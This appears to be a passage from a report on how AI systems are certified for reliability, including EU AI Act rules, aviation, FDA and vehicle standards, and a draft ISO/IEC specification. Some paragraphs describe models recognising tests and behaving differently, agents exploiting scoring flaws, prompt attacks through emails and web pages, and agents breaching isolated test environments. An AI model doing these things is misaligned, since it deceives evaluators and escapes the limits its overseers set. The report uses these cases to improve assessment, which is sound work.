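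An attacker causes a more extreme shift by looking for inputs on which the system fails. The risk then depends on the worst input the attacker can find and how often he can try it, not on the average failure probability. If one wording gets a forbidden answer 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Once somebody publishes the wording, it can become common overnight even if it had never appeared in any log, and the ratio bound then provides no guarantee.

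The hospital's summariser is less exposed to deliberate attacks because only radiologists write its inputs. An agent that reads emails or web pages takes in text from strangers, which could contain instructions meant to mislead it. A certificate for such an agent must either exclude deliberate attacks, which makes it much less useful, or rely on tests by people who try hard to break the system. Passing these tests shows only that the testers couldn't break the system in the time they had, and doesn't establish how often it would fail against the next attacker.

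### Models that recognise a test

Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and can then behave differently. This undermines the basic assumption of statistical testing, that a case is as likely to cause a failure in a test as in use. Suppose a model passes all of 3,000 tests. Normally this would show with 95% confidence that its failure probability p is at most one in a thousand. If the model detected that 90% of the cases were tests and passed them for that reason, only the other 300 would be informative, and the bound would rise to one in a hundred.

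The assessor doesn't know which cases the model recognised, so she can't make this correction reliably. More tests of the same kind don't help, because a model that is always safe and one that is safe only in tests would produce the same record. Monitoring the inputs doesn't help either if the requests in use are the ones the hospital expected.

Realistic tests reduce the problem. The hospital could insert old reports among the day's new ones, so that the model receives both through the same software and in the same format. It could also judge the model on a random sample of its real work, which leaves no separate test for the model to detect. Open-ended agents are harder to test this way, because a safe test often requires fake accounts, files or websites, and details in these can reveal that it is a test.

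Agents can also pass a test without doing the task, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which people then review. Any missed case counts as a success and makes the measured failure rate lower than the true one.

### Agents that alter their surroundings

The scan model doesn't affect the next scan, but an agent edits files, sends messages and changes settings, and may have to work with the results later. A failure can therefore cause further failures. Suppose an agent handles 6,000 small tasks a month for the hospital and makes a new mistake on 1% of them, or 60. If each failure, whether new or caused by an earlier one, leaves a wrong record that causes an average of half a further failure, the expected total is 120. If the limit is 120 failures a month, these further failures reduce the chance of staying within it from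 practically 100% to about half.

Standard tests miss this because each run starts in a fresh environment. The fresh start makes the statistics valid, since Ladkin requires every trial to begin from the same state, but it also removes the accumulated effects of earlier work. To measure those effects, a tester would have to let the agent work for a month in a copy of the hospital's systems and count that month as one trial. By the zero-failure bound, the tester would need 59 such trials without a bad month to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of months are good.

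An agent can also act outside the environment that its testers planned for. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) mentions a breach of OpenAI's infrastructure during evaluations on 19 July, one of several incidents in 2026 in which supposedly isolated test environments turned out not to be isolated. Isolation is usually a stated condition of such tests, and here the agents' own actions violated it. A certificate for an agent therefore can't assume that the agent's environment will stay fixed. It has to list what the agent may read, change and contact, and software that the agent can't alter has to enforce that list.

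## What certification schemes attest, and for how long

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, a notified body (an officially approved independent assessor) may certify an AI system for up to five years if the system falls under the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The limit is four years for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and biometric identification. Both limits appear on the European Commission's page for *Article 44* of the Act, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change them.

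A certificate's period of validity is the time until the system is due for reassessment. It differs from a reliability interval, which is the time over which a system has a stated probability of working without failure. Likewise, a driver with a ten-year licence may still crash during that time.

If the hospital's model had an R(30 days) of 0.95 and nothing changed, it would have about a 4% chance of going five years without missing an urgent finding. To claim an R of 0.95 for five years, with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 290 years of testing without a miss.

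### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy, failure probability or time interval. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

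One vendor of a scan-sorting model could therefore declare 99% accuracy, while another could declare a rate of one missed finding per 100,000 scans. Both could hold the same kind of certificate if their assessors considered these levels appropriate, and the hospital would find the difference only in the instructions.

Nobody can show at the outset that a model will perform consistently for its whole life, so the provider must also monitor the system after sale, following a plan included in the technical documentation. To give providers more flexibility, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dropped an earlier idea of a binding template for these plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The contents of these plans matter, especially how many scans somebody has to check each day.

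Many high-risk systems will never have a certificate from an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* has providers assess their own systems for every use in Annex III except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems may also assess their own if they have fully applied the relevant official standards. The four-year limit therefore matters only for some biometric systems. An employer who buys a hiring tool has to rely on the vendor's own assessment. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's requirements added.

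None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems covered by Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, and requirements such as those in Article 15 may be limited in those cases.

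Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a triage model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without the new certification, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Because the exemption depends on the design, a model could keep it while losing accuracy as its patients changed.

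### What ends a certificate or reopens the assessment

A certificate under the Act expires at the end of its period unless the provider asks for an extension and the system passes another assessment. A notified body can also suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate earlier if the system no longer meets the requirements. The body must act proportionately and give reasons, and the certificate can remain in force if the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. This process is slower than the hospital's lapse clause, under which an alarm takes the model out of use at once.

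A substantial modification also requires a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that this is a change to the system that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A customer who makes such a change legally becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

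Many ordinary changes are hard to classify as substantial or not. Schnurr describes a retailer that bought a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Using it to judge existing staff for promotion and adding video analysis would probably be a substantial modification. It's less clear whether using it for all advertised jobs, retraining it on the past year's applications or lowering the shortlist cut-off would be one. The hospital would face the same uncertainty if it opened a clinic for older patients or changed the model's alarm threshold through a setting the vendor had provided.

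Planned changes don't require a new assessment if the system continues to learn in use and the provider described them in the first assessment. This makes it practical to maintain a model, but the certificate can then last longer than the evidence for any one version. A model retrained every 90 days would go through about 20 versions in five years, each with only a short record. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, because a broader one leaves fewer later changes that require a new one.

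A change outside the system does not count as a modification. For example, the influenza season may double the share of urgent scans, or a new head of radiology may apply stricter criteria for diagnosing lung clots. In either case, the certificate stays in force unless monitoring reveals a problem and somebody acts on it.

One of Schnurr's examples shows how the two kinds of change can combine. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors for its surgical patients. System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation. System C watches for deterioration afterwards and uses A's estimate to set its alarm threshold, which is looser for low-risk patients to limit alerts. A's vendor then recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The update probably isn't a substantial modification of A, and C itself hasn't changed.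 But C now receives risk scores that mean something different from those it was tested on, so it may perform worse.

For example, suppose C misses 1% of deteriorations among patients whom A classes as high-risk and 5% among the rest. If deteriorating patients are split evenly between the two groups, C misses 3% overall. If the update leaves only 30% of them in the high-risk group and the miss rate within each group stays the same, C misses 3.8%. The ward could therefore become less reliable while the certificates for all four systems remain valid.

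General-purpose chatbots and agents fit this scheme even less well. Schnurr points out that they usually have no first assessment for a particular purpose, so there is nothing to compare a modification with. If an agent starts doing high-risk work that no operator gave it, the Act doesn't make clear who is responsible.

### Aircraft, medical devices and road vehicles

Aviation has the strictest well-known numerical targets, such as a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. These apply to aircraft systems, and developers don't have to measure a failure rate for the software inside them. Instead, the industry standard DO-178C sets objectives for how they specify, review and test the software, which become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. This is consistent with Butler and Finelli's finding that nobody could test software for long enough to demonstrate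 such a low failure rate.

A type certificate attests that an aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules. In the EU it has no expiry date. The holder must continue to report and correct unsafe conditions, regulators can order changes to aircraft already in service, and a major design change needs its own approval. The certificate therefore depends on constant supervision of the fleet rather than on an initial forecast.

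The 2026 European Union regulation requires new EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account, but those requirements don't apply directly to aircraft. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure similar to the EU's exemption for planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan may need one. The authorisation has no fixed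 expiry date.

Such a plan can contain numerical limits. The triage model's vendor could promise to release a retrained version only if a test on new scans showed, with 95% confidence, that it missed urgent findings on fewer than 1.7% of them. That would suit the hospital's looser definition of failure. But each test adds another chance of approving a bad version. If the vendor tested 20 versions over five years and every one was just bad enough to deserve rejection, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass. The plan should therefore limit the chance of a wrong release over its whole duration. Each test also uses scans collected before the release, so the forecast for the next month still depends on conditions staying similar.

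In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to changes over time.

For autonomous vehicles, the American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. Developers choose most of the measures and targets themselves, and an independent assessor checks the argument. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case remain true in operation. An indicator counting illegal passes of school buses would have revealed the failures that did not appear in Waymo's injury figures.

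ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on AI components in road vehicles, from choosing training data to monitoring after release. Like UL 4600, it sets no value of R(T), the reliability over a fixed time T, that every learned component must reach. A developer could still claim a value of R(T) in a safety case, and the assessor would then have to judge the evidence for it.

### A draft standard for reliability assessment

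ISO/IEC TS 25570, a technical specification in preparation on assessing the reliability of AI systems, comes closest to addressing the hospital's question. National standards bodies voted on the proposal between October 2024 and January 2025. Work began on 12 February 2025, according to *Information Technology*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. *Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, an entry in StandICT.eu's European catalogue of standards, still listed it as a working draft in July 2026. The proposal's timetable runs to May 2027.

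ISO/IEC's outline of August 2024, which is not adopted text, defines a "reliability level" as a measure of failure-free operation "for specified period of time under stated conditions". This restores the time period and the conditions, which are missing from the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of reliability that the outline also includes. The outline then defines the reliability of the whole system as a "collective measure" of its levels in different modes of operation, but doesn't explain how to combine them. To assess a claim about a month without failure, an assessor would have to know how much the system will be used in each mode, which again requires forecasting the operational profile.

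The outline's method is mostly headings. It lists the nonhomogeneous Poisson process (whose failure rate can vary over time), spline models, Musa's basic execution time model, and the Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull models. Several of these are the reliability growth models that researchers fitted to driverless-car data, and they have little data to fit when failures are as rare as the hospital's strict target requires. In their standard form, they also don't include the mix of inputs, so they can't predict how a new scanner or clinic will affect the failure rate.

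It is also unclear what will count as a failure under the specification. ISO/IEC's proposal says that reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct, safe or robust. But in one of its sample cases, the outline calls it a reliability failure when an AI agent proposes overlapping or otherwise incorrect meetings. The two statements are compatible if the reliability assessor only counts wrong outputs after somebody else has identified them, but identifying them is the expensive part for the hospital.

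### Checking the banking example

The outline's main numerical example is a business-rule engine (software that applies written rules) in a banking product. After extensive testing, its developers reportedly found that the probability of one hour without failure was 10^−8. They then set a target of an 85% chance of running for 24 hours without failure, and found and fixed 45 more potential failures. The engine has since run with no reported failures.

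The target is modest. With a constant failure rate, the mean time to failure is

24 / ln(1/0.85) ≈ 148 hours,

or about six days. The chance of 30 days without a failure would be 0.85^30, which is less than 1%. By the zero-failure bound, showing that the engine meets the 24-hour target with 95% confidence would take about 18 days of running without a failure. The outline doesn't give the length of the later record, and an absence of reported failures shows little unless somebody checks the results.

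The starting figure is hard to believe. A 10^−8 probability of running for an hour without failure implies more than 18 failures an hour, or one every three and a quarter minutes. If the 45 faults caused these failures equally often, each fault would have caused one about every two and a half hours, yet extensive testing had missed them all. The 10^−8 may have been meant as the probability of failure, but then the engine would already have been far better than the 85% target, and the developers would have had no reason to set that target.

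The example also provides little evidence about learned models. The developers could find faults in a rule engine by analysing its code and then correct them one at a time, whereas a trained network has no list of rules to correct. The example does not include any change in the bank's customers or transactions either.

### Counting changes to a hosted model

Another of the outline's sample cases is the product mentioned earlier that always calls the latest version of a vendor's language model and sometimes stops working after an update. According to the outline, the product's makers can measure how often such breaking changes occur, even though they can't predict the dates. This treats the vendor's updates as random events in the product's surroundings.

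Suppose there were two breaking changes in the past year. If they arrive at a constant average rate, the best estimate of the chance of 30 days without one is about 85%. But two events are weak evidence, and the 95% lower bound is only about 60%. The calculation also assumes that the vendor will keep updating the model as it did before, so the old count would be a poor guide if the release schedule changed. The product's makers could improve its reliability more by paying for a fixed version of the model.

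The method works best for obvious failures, such as output in the wrong format. If an update makes the model's summaries slightly less accurate, the makers may not recognise it as a breaking change, so the count will be too low.

### Certifying the process or the result

None of the schemes described here requires a certified numerical R(T) for an AI component. The specification in preparation would provide methods for estimating R(T), but its scope is assessment, and its outline sets no required level.

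| Scheme | What it attests | Main evidence | Period | What reopens or ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act certificate | The system meets the Act's requirements for its intended purpose | Technical documentation and quality management | Up to 5 years (Annex I) or 4 (Annex III), renewable | Substantial modification, finding of non-compliance, expiry |
| Aircraft type certificate | The design meets airworthiness rules | Analysis, tests and development records | No fixed end in the EU | Major design change, unsafe condition, revocation |
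| FDA authorisation with a change plan | The device may be sold and changed as planned | Device data and the plan's test methods | No fixed end | Change outside the plan, safety action by the FDA |
| UL 4600 assessment | The safety case meets the standard | Argument, tests and data from operation | As long as the safety case remains valid | Change or new data that undermines a claim |
| TS 25570 outline (not adopted) | Would estimate reliability for a stated period | Failure records and a statistical model | The stated period | Not specified |

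Certifying how a company builds and monitors a system has two advantages over certifying a failure probability. An assessor can check in a few weeks whether the hospital's vendor keeps test data separate, labels enough scans and has a working fallback, while testing under the strict definition of failure would take nearly five years. A duty to monitor also still applies when something unforeseen happens, such as the arrival of an unfamiliar scanner, which an R(T) calculated from last year's scans does not cover.

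Process certificates also make it easier to repair a system. Suppose the vendor finds a way to halve the model's missed findings. If every update voided the certificate and restarted a five-year test, the vendor would have a strong reason to leave the worse version in use. A plan agreed in advance lets the vendor release the better version once it passes the plan's tests.

A good process can still produce an unreliable system. Two vendors can follow the same procedures and end up with miss rates that differ a hundredfold, and a hospital couldn't use their certificates to choose between them. Providers also strongly influence what assessors check, because they write the intended purpose, propose the accuracy metric and draw up the monitoring plan. For most uses in Annex III, they also do the assessment themselves. A monitoring plan with too few labels could satisfy a checklist and still leave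 a serious decline undetected for months.

Under the hospital's looser definition, ten days of labelled scans can support a numerical limit on misses, so there's no need to accept a process certificate alone. Under the strict definition, that number is missing, and monitoring reacts too late to make up for it.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics but does not specify which ones, so a vendor could already make a more informative claim. It could declare an upper bound on the miss rate, with its confidence level, the scans that support it and the conditions under which it holds. It could also state how many checked scans its monitor needs to detect a doubling of that rate. The hospital could then calculate what these figures imply for its own 30 days, even though the certificate runs for five years.
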